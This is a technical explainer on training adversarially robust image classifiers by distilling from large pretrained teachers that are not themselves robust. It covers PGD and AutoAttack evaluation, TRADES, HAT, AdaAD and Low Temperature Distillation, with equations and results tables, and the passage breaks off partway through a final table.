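# Training Adversarially Robust Models with Large Pretrained Teachers That Are Not Robust Themselves

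## Why a non-robust teacher might still be useful

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers even when someone has altered its inputs to cause mistakes. Most image classifiers lack it. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate network mislabel almost any photograph. The most dependable remedy so far is adversarial training, which means altering images to fool the network throughout its training and teaching it to label them correctly. Knowledge distillation is a separate technique in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher).

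Since 2019, researchers have combined adversarial training with knowledge distillation, usually with a teacher that was itself adversarially trained. A less obvious choice of teacher is a large pretrained model such as CLIP or DINOv2, which is accurate on normal images but has almost no robustness to attacks. Whether such a teacher can help a student become robust depends on where the student's robustness comes from.

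### Attacks and how to measure them

Let $f_\theta$ be a classifier with parameters $\theta$ that maps an image $x$ to a probability for each class, and let $y$ be the correct class. An adversarial example is an image $x+\delta$ that the classifier gets wrong even though it classifies $x$ correctly and the perturbation $\delta$ is small. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$. Most work on images requires $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, so no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Common budgets are 4/255 and 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

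Finding the worst possible $\delta$ for a deep network is impractical, so attackers climb towards it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\,\mathrm{CE}(y, f_\theta(x^{t}))\big)\Big)$$

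CE is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single correct class is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that class. Each step moves every pixel by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, then the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings the result back within the budget. "20-step PGD" repeats this twenty times. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

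In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated robustness figures to the PGD attack's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of this loss can round to zero in floating-point arithmetic, and the attack makes no progress. In one published defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant made the attack far more effective, even though it changed none of the model's decisions. This is an example of gradient masking, where a model looks robust because the attack has no useful gradient to follow.

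Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model. They tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but two of the models, and for 13 it was more than 10% lower. So robust accuracy measured with PGD is best read as an upper bound, and the true value could be lower unless the reported one is 0%.

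### Training against attacks

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(y, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, in practice a few steps of PGD against the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. A wide residual network reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with normal training. After adversarial training at 8/255, it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Network size mattered a good deal. Small networks that could classify clean digits well gave the same answer for every image when trained against a strong adversary.

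The lost clean accuracy is typical, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy case that explains how it can arise. Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the correct label flips every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that has learned the pattern perfectly makes no errors on clean points, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push every point across a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

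Their training method, TRADES, splits the loss into a clean term and an adversarial term:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. The clean term trains the model to classify the unaltered image correctly. The adversarial term trains it only to keep its prediction the same under attack. This term doesn't use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the adversarial term counts relative to the clean term. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised robust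 accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares TRADES with the plain min-max method for fine-tuning pretrained models and finds that TRADES does better overall, by a margin that grows with model size. For attention-based architectures, which most versions of CLIP and DINOv2 use, the two methods performed about equally well.

### What a teacher's outputs contain

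The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, and distillation adds a temperature $T$ to it:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If the logits for an image are 8 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03% at $T=1$, and 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at $T=4$. The order is the same, but at $T=4$ it is much easier to see that this cat looks somewhat like a dog and very little like a truck. A full set of class probabilities used as a training target is called a soft label, as opposed to the hard label "cat".

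Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student on a weighted mix of the two. With $g$ for the teacher and a superscript for the temperature, the loss is

$$\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g^{T}(x), f_\theta^{T}(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

The factor $T^2$ compensates for the temperature, which shrinks the gradients of the soft part by a factor of about $T^2$. At very high temperatures, and with the logits centred on zero, minimising the soft part becomes equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits.

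Training a student to match a teacher's soft labels can greatly improve its accuracy. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made only 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels at $T=20$. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After the bias for that class was adjusted, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned about them from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on other digits. An accurate teacher can provide this extra information, which hard labels lack.

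### Large pretrained models under attack

A large pretrained model can lose nearly all its accuracy under attack. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture's features (the vector of numbers the encoder computes) with the features of a short phrase for each class. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, fell from 59.72% on clean images to 0.00% under a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. Across 16 datasets, average accuracy fell from 61.51% to 0.06%, and the highest accuracy under attack on any of them was 0.60%. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) also reports a sharp drop under AutoAttack with a smaller budget of 1/255.

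DINOv2 is Meta's image encoder, trained on images without captions or labels. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) put a simple classifier on top of eight versions of it and measured between 79.8% and 86.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet. Under PGD at 8/255, accuracy fell to between 0.0% and 0.9%. They also ran an attack that uses no label or classifier and only pushes the image's features away from their original values. The cosine similarity between the features before and after fell to between 0.01 and 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The representation itself is therefore not robust, which makes any classifier built on it vulnerable too.

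Larger systems can also collapse under attack. LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, relies on CLIP's encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), its captioning score on the COCO photographs drops from 121.30 to 12.86 at 4/255. With an adversarially fine-tuned encoder, the score starts lower, at 108.69, but falls only to 67.22. Some models of this kind hold up better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found that Llama 3.2 Vision's drop on visual questions levelled off at around 10 percentage points, and that robustness did not follow ordinary benchmark accuracy. The figures for CLIP and DINOv2 as classifiers, though, are clear evidence that they are not robust.

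### Distilling on clean images alone

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) ran the simplest test of what a student inherits from such a teacher, using much smaller networks than CLIP. The students trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, with the teacher's soft labels as their only targets ($\alpha=1$, $T=30$). MobileNetV2 is a compact network for phones, and WideResNet is a large one with about twenty times as many parameters. Robust accuracy is accuracy under 20-step PGD.

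| Teacher | Teacher clean / robust | Student | Student clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.75% / 0.0% | ResNet-18 | 94.92% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.75% / 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% / 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 76.54% / 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% / 40.13% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 76.54% / 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet | 84.41% / 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% / 5.46% |
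| TRADES WideResNet | 84.92% / 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% / 21.69% |

The ordinary teacher had no robustness, and it passed on only its accuracy. The zero robustness scores are consistent with what happened to defensive distillation, a scheme from *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) that later attacks broke. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 passed on most of its robustness, although neither of its students was trained on attacked images. This surprising result means that soft labels on clean images can carry some information about how the teacher behaves near those images.

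This transfer of robustness is also fragile. The two WideResNet teachers were at least as robust as the ResNet-18 but passed on far less robustness to their students. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, a teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%. With the ResNet-18 teacher and MobileNetV2 student, mixing in a little of the true label by lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.95 cut the student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 9.65% and raised its clean accuracy to 91.58%. A plausible explanation is that a large teacher fits its training images so closely that its soft labels on them are nearly hard labels, so the student gets something close to ordinary training. The 92.49% clean accuracy of the third teacher's student, eight points above the teacher's own, is consistent with this.

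### Taking robustness from the training instead

A student trained only on clean images can get robustness only from its teacher. Adversarial training provides another source, because the inner maximisation finds attacks on the student and the outer step trains the student to resist them, whatever target the loss uses. The teacher then only has to provide a better target than the label $y$, such as a soft label $g(x)$ in the clean term of TRADES. It can compute this target from unaltered images, on which CLIP and DINOv2 perform best, so the loss need not depend on how the teacher behaves under attack.

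Better targets help robustness only if the student ends up more robust than the same student adversarially trained on plain labels. The TRADES figures above are a reason to doubt that it will. Pulling the student hard towards a very accurate model's clean predictions could act like lowering $\beta$, which raises clean accuracy but reduces robustness.

Non-robust teachers are appealing in practice because accurate pretrained models are widely available, while robust models are plentiful mainly at small scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers more than thirty pretrained models, some trained on 1.2 million images and others on billions. For the small-scale dataset CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, could take teachers with up to 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack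 from the public leaderboard RobustBench. However, they found that stronger teachers can produce weaker students.

Adversarial training requires so much compute that it becomes difficult at larger scale. Every training step must first generate new attacks, and each step of each attack needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. According to Zhang and colleagues, this typically makes training more than ten times slower. Goldblum and colleagues needed 41 hours on one graphics card to train a MobileNetV2 adversarially, compared with 5 hours for distillation on clean images. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning of a mid-sized CLIP model on ImageNet took about 10 hours on a single A100, while the next size up took about 6 days on four. Adversarial pretraining from scratch takes far more compute. The largest model in *Double Visual Defense*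 (2025) occupied a TPU v4-512 pod, a cluster of Google's AI chips, for about a week, even with attacks of only two to four steps. In October 2026, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) still describes robust foundation models as a "compelling possibility".

Using a non-robust teacher saves the compute needed to make the teacher robust. The student still needs adversarial training, which takes as much compute as before. The teacher adds little to this, because its outputs on clean images require no attack and can be computed in advance.

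Goldblum and colleagues tried this arrangement too, in an appendix. They adversarially trained MobileNetV2 students to match, on attacked images, an ordinary teacher's output on the clean ones. The students became robust even though their teachers were not, reaching 44.61% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18 teacher and 42.51% with a WideResNet. But the same network reached 46.90% with plain adversarial training, 44.79% with TRADES, and 50.42% with a robust WideResNet teacher. The ordinary teachers had added a little clean accuracy (84.18% and 84.43%, against 83.59% for TRADES) and no robustness. Both had been trained on the same CIFAR-10 images as the student, so they could teach it little that wasn't already in the labels. By contrast, the original CLIP was trained on 400 million images and DINOv2 on 142 million.

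## Where the teacher enters the student's loss

In that last experiment, Goldblum and colleagues used the ordinary teacher's output on a clean image as the student's target for the attacked version of that image. A teacher's output can also appear elsewhere in the loss, and its position determines whether the teacher's own weakness under attack harms the student.

### A general loss

Let $q(x)$ be the teacher's class probabilities for an image $x$, $p(x)$ the student's, and $x'$ the attacked image. Nearly every method in this area minimises a version of

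$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ D\big(t_{\text{clean}},\, p(x)\big) + \beta\, D\big(t_{\text{adv}},\, p(x')\big)\Big], \qquad x' = \arg\max_{\|u-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} A(u)$$

Here $D$ is a measure of mismatch, such as cross-entropy, KL divergence or the squared difference between logits. In *Learning Robustness at Test-Time from a Non-Robust Teacher*, Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) write plain adversarial training and TRADES in much the same form.

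Each term in a method's loss has one of three targets: the correct label, the teacher's output, or the student's own output on the clean image. If the target comes from the teacher, the method must specify whether the teacher runs on $x$ or $x'$. It must also specify the quantity $A$ that the attack increases, which can depend on the student alone or on both models.

Low Temperature Distillation puts a non-robust teacher's soft labels in the clean term of the TRADES loss. Boundary-guided training uses an ordinarily trained network's logits on clean images as the target for attacked images. Bianchettin and colleagues' TgRA uses the teacher's output on clean images in both terms. Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), RSLAD and AdaAD are methods for robust teachers. Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT) is a special case.

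| Method | Teacher | Clean-term target | Adversarial-term target | Models the attack runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | None | No clean term | Label $y$ | Student |
| TRADES | None | Label $y$ | Student's $p(x)$ | Student |
| Low Temperature Distillation | Non-robust | $q(x)$ | Student's $p(x)$ | Student |
| Boundary-guided training | Non-robust | None in the basic version | $q(x)$, as logits | Student |
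| TgRA | Non-robust | $q(x)$ | $q(x)$ | Student |
| ARD | Robust | Label $y$ | $q(x)$ | Student |
| RSLAD | Robust | $q(x)$ | $q(x)$ | Student |
| AdaAD | Robust | $q(x)$ | $q(x')$ | Student and teacher |
| HAT | Non-robust | Label $y$ | Student's $p(x)$, plus an extra term | Student |

TgRA and RSLAD have the same form but use different kinds of teacher. In both, the attack pushes the student's output away from $q(x)$, which stays fixed during the attack, so the gradient passes only through the student. AdaAD's attack runs the teacher at every step and differentiates through both models. Introspective Adversarial Distillation, another method for robust teachers, doesn't fit neatly into the table. Lee and Chung describe it as estimating how reliable the teacher is on attacked images and weighting the distillation loss accordingly.

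### Why the teacher's behaviour under attack drops out

Suppose the target for the attacked image is the teacher's output on the clean one, and KL divergence measures the mismatch. For a single image, the worst case over the allowed perturbations is

$$R(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Because KL divergence is positive whenever the two outputs differ, $R(x)=0$ exactly when $p(x+\delta)=q(x)$ for every allowed $\delta$. This includes $\delta=0$, so the student matches the teacher on the clean image, and no attack within the budget can change the student's predicted class. If this held for every test image, the student's robust accuracy would equal the teacher's clean accuracy.

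The teacher appears in this expression only through $q(x)$, its output on the clean image, so the loss doesn't depend on the teacher's outputs on attacked images. Two teachers with identical outputs on clean images would give the student the same loss, attacks and gradients, even if one had 0% robust accuracy and the other 70%.

Low Temperature Distillation has the same ideal solution, although its teacher appears only in the clean term. The adversarial term is zero when the student's output is constant over the region, and the clean term is also zero if that constant is $q(x)$. The two designs differ in how they trade off the terms before training reaches that solution.

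Running the teacher on the attacked image changes the ideal solution. The divergence between $q(x')$ and $p(x')$ is zero throughout the region only if the student reproduces the teacher's output at every point, including its mistakes. A student that matched CLIP perfectly would therefore have CLIP's robust accuracy, which is close to zero.

### What prevents a perfect match

Real students don't reach $R(x)=0$, partly because their capacity is limited. The student has to keep its output constant in a small cube around each image and still change it between images of different classes, which takes a more complicated function than clean classification does. Another obstacle is that a few steps of PGD find only a lower bound on the maximum, so the true worst case can be larger than the training loss.

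Even a perfect match on the training images would not guarantee a match on new ones. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared several training methods in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They found that the three most robust, including plain adversarial training and TRADES, did much better on training images than on test images, with and without an attack. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and improved its test accuracy both with and without an attack. Soft labels from a teacher trained on far more images might also narrow the gap.

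The targets themselves can also conflict. If two training images differ by less than $2\varepsilon$ at every pixel, the image halfway between them lies within the budget of both. The student gives that image a single output, so if the two targets differ, it must miss at least one of them. Yang and colleagues measured how close images of different classes actually come, using the largest difference at any pixel as the distance:

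| Dataset | Usual budget $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure for training pairs leaves out three of 73,257 images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet's classes, had three duplicate pairs and two noisy images. Apart from these, every distance is larger than $2\varepsilon$. Restricted ImageNet's $\varepsilon$ is unusually small, but its classes would still be more than $2\varepsilon$ (about 0.063) apart at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

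Yang and colleagues also proved that this kind of separation guarantees that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier picks the class containing the image nearest to its input. A clean cat image is at distance 0 from the cats and at least $2r$ from every other class. An attack of size $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so the cats are still at least as near as any other class. The proof uses the distance to every image that a class could contain, but a training set includes only a sample of those images. The result therefore rules out one reason why robustness might be impossible on these datasets, but it does not show how to train the classifier.

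These measurements cover only pairs with different labels. Soft labels can also differ within a class, for example if the teacher gives "dog" 25% on one cat photograph and 5% on a near-duplicate. The student then can't match both targets exactly, but it can still classify both images correctly as long as the teacher's most probable class is correct for each.

### A three-class example

In an invented example, the teacher and student classify a picture of a cat as cat, dog or truck. The teacher's output on the clean picture is (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). An attack has moved the student's output to (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), so the student now predicts "dog".

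For a target $t$ and student logits $z$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(t,p) = -\sum_i t_i z_i + \log\sum_j \exp(z_j), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - t_j$$

Gradient descent raises a class's logit if the student gives the class less probability than the target does, and lowers it if the student gives more. The table compares three targets for the attacked picture. In the last row, the teacher has also received the attacked picture and returned (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). The final column shows the student's output after one descent step of size 1 on the logits.

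| Target | Loss | Gradient (cat, dog, truck) | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: (1, 0, 0) | 1.204 | (−0.70, 0.60, 0.10) | (0.59, 0.32, 0.09) |
| Teacher on the clean picture: (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 1.086 | (−0.40, 0.35, 0.05) | (0.46, 0.44, 0.10) |
| Teacher on the attacked picture: (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.635 | (0.25, −0.30, 0.05) | (0.21, 0.71, 0.08) |

The label and the clean soft label both push the student back towards "cat". The soft label pushes a little over half as hard, and its gradient vanishes once the student's output reaches (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), while the label's gradient continues until the student puts all its probability on "cat". If the target is the teacher's output on the attacked picture, the gradient's signs for cat and dog reverse, and training strengthens the mistake. This target also gives the lowest loss of the three, so a student that makes the same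 mistake as its teacher appears to be doing well.

The attack in this example targets the student, so it may fool the teacher less than the last row assumes. A non-robust teacher might still predict "cat" on some pictures that fool the student, but the loss does not ensure this.

In the same example, the nearest output to the clean soft label in which cat and dog tie is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), at a KL divergence of 0.111. If the worst-case divergence over the region is below 0.111, no attack in that region can change the student's answer. The attacked output in the example is at 0.340. Softer targets require a closer match, because the threshold falls from 0.693 for a one-hot label to only about 0.002 for a hesitant teacher output of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25).

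The choice of $A$ also affects which perturbation the attack finds. If the student's output were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), its divergence from the clean soft label would be 0.650, almost twice that of the wrong answer. An attack that maximises this divergence could therefore select a perturbation that makes the student overconfident in the right class, whereas one that maximises cross-entropy with the label would select the perturbation that makes the student answer "dog".

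### AdaAD and robust teachers on attacked images

Huang and colleagues proposed Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (AdaAD) in 2023, which uses the teacher's output on the attacked image. The attack searches the allowed region around the clean image for the point where student and teacher disagree most, and training then reduces that disagreement. A second loss term reduces their disagreement on the clean image, and the two terms are weighted by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. With a robust teacher, the target on the attacked image is usually still right, and it also reflects how the teacher's confidence changes around the clean image. With a non-robust teacher, the attack would tend to find points where the teacher is wrong and the student is right, because disagreement is large there, and training would then teach the student the teacher's error.

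*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) reports that AdaAD's robustness on CIFAR-100 dropped significantly when PGD against the student alone replaced its joint attack.

Lee and Chung compared AdaAD with RSLAD, which uses the robust teacher's clean output throughout, on ResNet-18 students trained on CIFAR-10. With a moderately robust teacher, AdaAD reached 52.43% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and RSLAD 50.58%, compared with 46.46% for TRADES, which uses no teacher. With a teacher whose own robust accuracy was 63.38%, AdaAD fell to 43.27% and RSLAD to 40.57%. With the most robust teacher, at 73.71%, they reached 44.55% and 44.42%. AdaAD did better with all three teachers, though only slightly with the most robust one. The choice of teacher mattered far more than the choice of method, and the latter two teachers left students less robust than TRADES did.

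### Helper-based Adversarial Training

HAT deliberately runs a non-robust network on attacked images because its mistakes on them are useful. The method addresses excessive margin, a side effect of adversarial training. The margin is the distance from an image to the decision boundary in a given direction. To resist attacks of size $\varepsilon$, a classifier needs a margin of more than $\varepsilon$ in every direction, and any further margin adds no robustness at that budget. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin more than necessary in some of the directions that attacks take, and argued that this lowers clean accuracy. For example, a boundary moved too far from the cat images may put some dog images on the wrong side.

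Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) report results consistent with this in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*. They trained models on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with increasing perturbation budgets. Robust accuracy rose by less with each increase, while clean accuracy kept falling. To address this, they give each image a budget suited to its margin and have the student match a teacher's logits on clean images. They chose a weakly robust teacher, for example one trained at 6/255, because its decision boundary stays closer to that of an ordinary network.

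HAT instead adds a third term to TRADES. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, who adapted the method to detect images unlike the training data, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}}(x,y) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\tilde y,\, p(x+2\delta)\big)$$

A standard network first trains on clean images, before the student's training starts. For each training image $x$, the usual attack on the student then finds a perturbation $\delta$. Doubling $\delta$ gives the helper example $x+2\delta$, which lies in the same direction from $x$ but outside the budget. The helper example's label $\tilde y$ is the class that the standard network predicts for $x+\delta$.

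Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 8/255 and the standard network classifies the attacked image of a cat as a dog. The TRADES term trains the student to keep predicting "cat" up to 8/255 in the direction of the attack, and the helper term trains it to predict "dog" at 16/255. Because the terms apply at different distances, the student can satisfy both, but only by placing its decision boundary between those distances. A person would probably still see a cat at 16/255, which is why Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe the helpers as "wrongly labelled examples".

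The method thus depends on the standard network being easy to fool. If that network correctly classified $x+\delta$ as "cat", the helper term would train the student to do the same at 16/255, and the margin would grow. The same happens whenever an attack on the student fails to fool the standard network.

The basic recipe in the *Helper-based Adversarial Training* code release uses a standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to label helper examples for another ResNet-18 trained on the same images, with $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=0.5$. The student reached 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy at 8/255. The standard network only indicates which class lies in the direction of the attack and adds no knowledge from outside the training set. With extra training images and other improvements, a larger WideResNet-28-10 reached 91.30% clean and 62.50% robust accuracy.

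In an independent comparison, HAT's advantage over TRADES was smaller and less consistent than the original claim of a notable gain in accuracy suggests. Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, trained WideResNet-34-10 networks three times with each method and averaged the results:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean / AutoAttack |
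|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.02% / 53.98% | 62.20% / 28.66% |
| TRADES | 85.86% / 54.31% | 62.23% / 29.07% |
| HAT | 86.98% / 54.63% | 60.42% / 29.42% |

On CIFAR-10, HAT improved clean accuracy over TRADES by 1.1 percentage points and robust accuracy by 0.3. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy by 0.35 points but lowered clean accuracy, which it was meant to improve, by 1.8 points. Yang, Kong and Kim were proposing a competing method, so they had less reason to tune HAT carefully, but the CIFAR-100 result is still evidence against excess margin as a general explanation for lost accuracy.

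## Soft labels for the clean images

Helper-based Adversarial Training uses a non-robust network's mistakes. Such a network classifies unaltered images well, so a more direct approach is to replace the labels in the clean term of TRADES with its outputs on those images. This can help only if the labels are poor targets. They may be, because some images are ambiguous even before an attack, and an attack can make a clear image ambiguous without changing its label.

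### Labels that don't fit their images

A one-hot label gives probability 1 to one class and 0 to the rest. Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, point to images for which this is plainly wrong. Some handwritten digits in MNIST could pass for either of two numbers. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one label. ImageNet also has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook".

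Chen and Lee measure the harm as the average KL divergence between an image's true class probabilities and the model's output. Suppose a model with two classes can output either (0.999, 0.001) or the slightly softer (0.99, 0.01). The softer output is closer to the truth whenever the second class's true probability is above about 0.004, so even mild ambiguity justifies it. Softening further, from (0.80, 0.20) to (0.75, 0.25), only helps if the second class's true probability is more than a fifth, and few images are that ambiguous. Chen and Lee therefore argue for labels that are only slightly soft. In simulations where 3% of the data was ambiguous, a model with mildly soft outputs had a lower average divergence than one with one-hot outputs.

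Dong, Liu and Shang (2022), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, make a different argument, which concerns the attacked images. Adversarial training copies each image's label to its attacked version, although the attack has added evidence for some other class. If the attack lowers the true probability of "cat" from 1 to 0.9 across a group of similar pictures, labelling them all "cat" is roughly like giving 10% of them a wrong label. For a one-step attack on an ideal classifier $f$, which outputs the true probabilities, they prove that the distortion is at least

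$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\big(1-f(x)_y\big)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

The distortion is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of classes. $L$ bounds how fast the classifier's output changes near the image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ bound its curvature. For small budgets, the guaranteed distortion grows with $\varepsilon$. It also grows with $1-f(x)_y$, the image's ambiguity before the attack. The bound does not guarantee any distortion for a perfectly clear image.

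Dong and colleagues use this to explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while it keeps rising on training images. In one experiment, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once and trained a network normally on the fixed results. When the attack used perturbations of up to 16/255, test accuracy rose and then fell markedly, as it does with noisy labels. There was no such fall when they replaced the attack with random noise of up to 80/255. Overfitting also disappeared when the adversarial perturbations were small or when they kept only the images that an ensemble of models classified most confidently.

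Label noise is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that images of different classes are much further apart than any usual attack can reach. An attacked cat can still be a cat and yet look more like a dog than it did. The case for label noise as a cause of robust overfitting is good, but the amount of noise at 8/255 is harder to know, because nobody can observe the "true" probabilities of an attacked photograph and the frozen-image experiment shows the effect most clearly at twice the usual budget.

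A non-robust teacher can address only part of this problem, because it can estimate how ambiguous a clean image is, but its output on an attacked image is nearly useless. Dong and colleagues therefore relabel the attacked images with an adversarially trained network. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, also attribute robust overfitting to overconfident targets and observe that robust models tend to give smoother and better-calibrated outputs.

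In TRADES, softening the targets for clean images indirectly softens the targets for attacked images too, because the adversarial term uses the student's own output on the clean image as its target. If the clean term trains the student to be 100% sure of "cat", the adversarial term trains it toward the same excessive confidence on the attacked image.

### Low Temperature Distillation

Chen and Lee's Low Temperature Distillation (LTD) first trains a teacher on clean images with one-hot labels. The teacher has the same architecture as the student and reaches at least 94.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100. Its soft label for an image $x$ at temperature $T$ is $q^T(x)$.

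The student then trains for 120 epochs. At each step, an eight-step PGD attack looks for an $x'$ that raises the student's cross-entropy with the original label $y$, so the hard label still guides the attack. The student minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(q^{T}(x),\,p(x)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

with $\beta$ around 6. This is TRADES with $q^T(x)$ in place of $y$. Standard distillation uses the same temperature for both models, as Hinton and colleagues did for the soft part of their loss. In LTD, the temperature applies only to the teacher, and the student's stays at 1 during both training and use.

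All robust accuracies below are measured under AutoAttack, at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a separate improvement to adversarial training that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs.

| Dataset and network | Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| | TRADES + LTD | 85.63% | 55.09% |
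| | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| | AWP + LTD | 85.21% | 56.90% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | AWP | 60.38% | 28.86% |
| | AWP + LTD | 64.32% | 31.13% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Earlier model | 64.02% | 34.96% |
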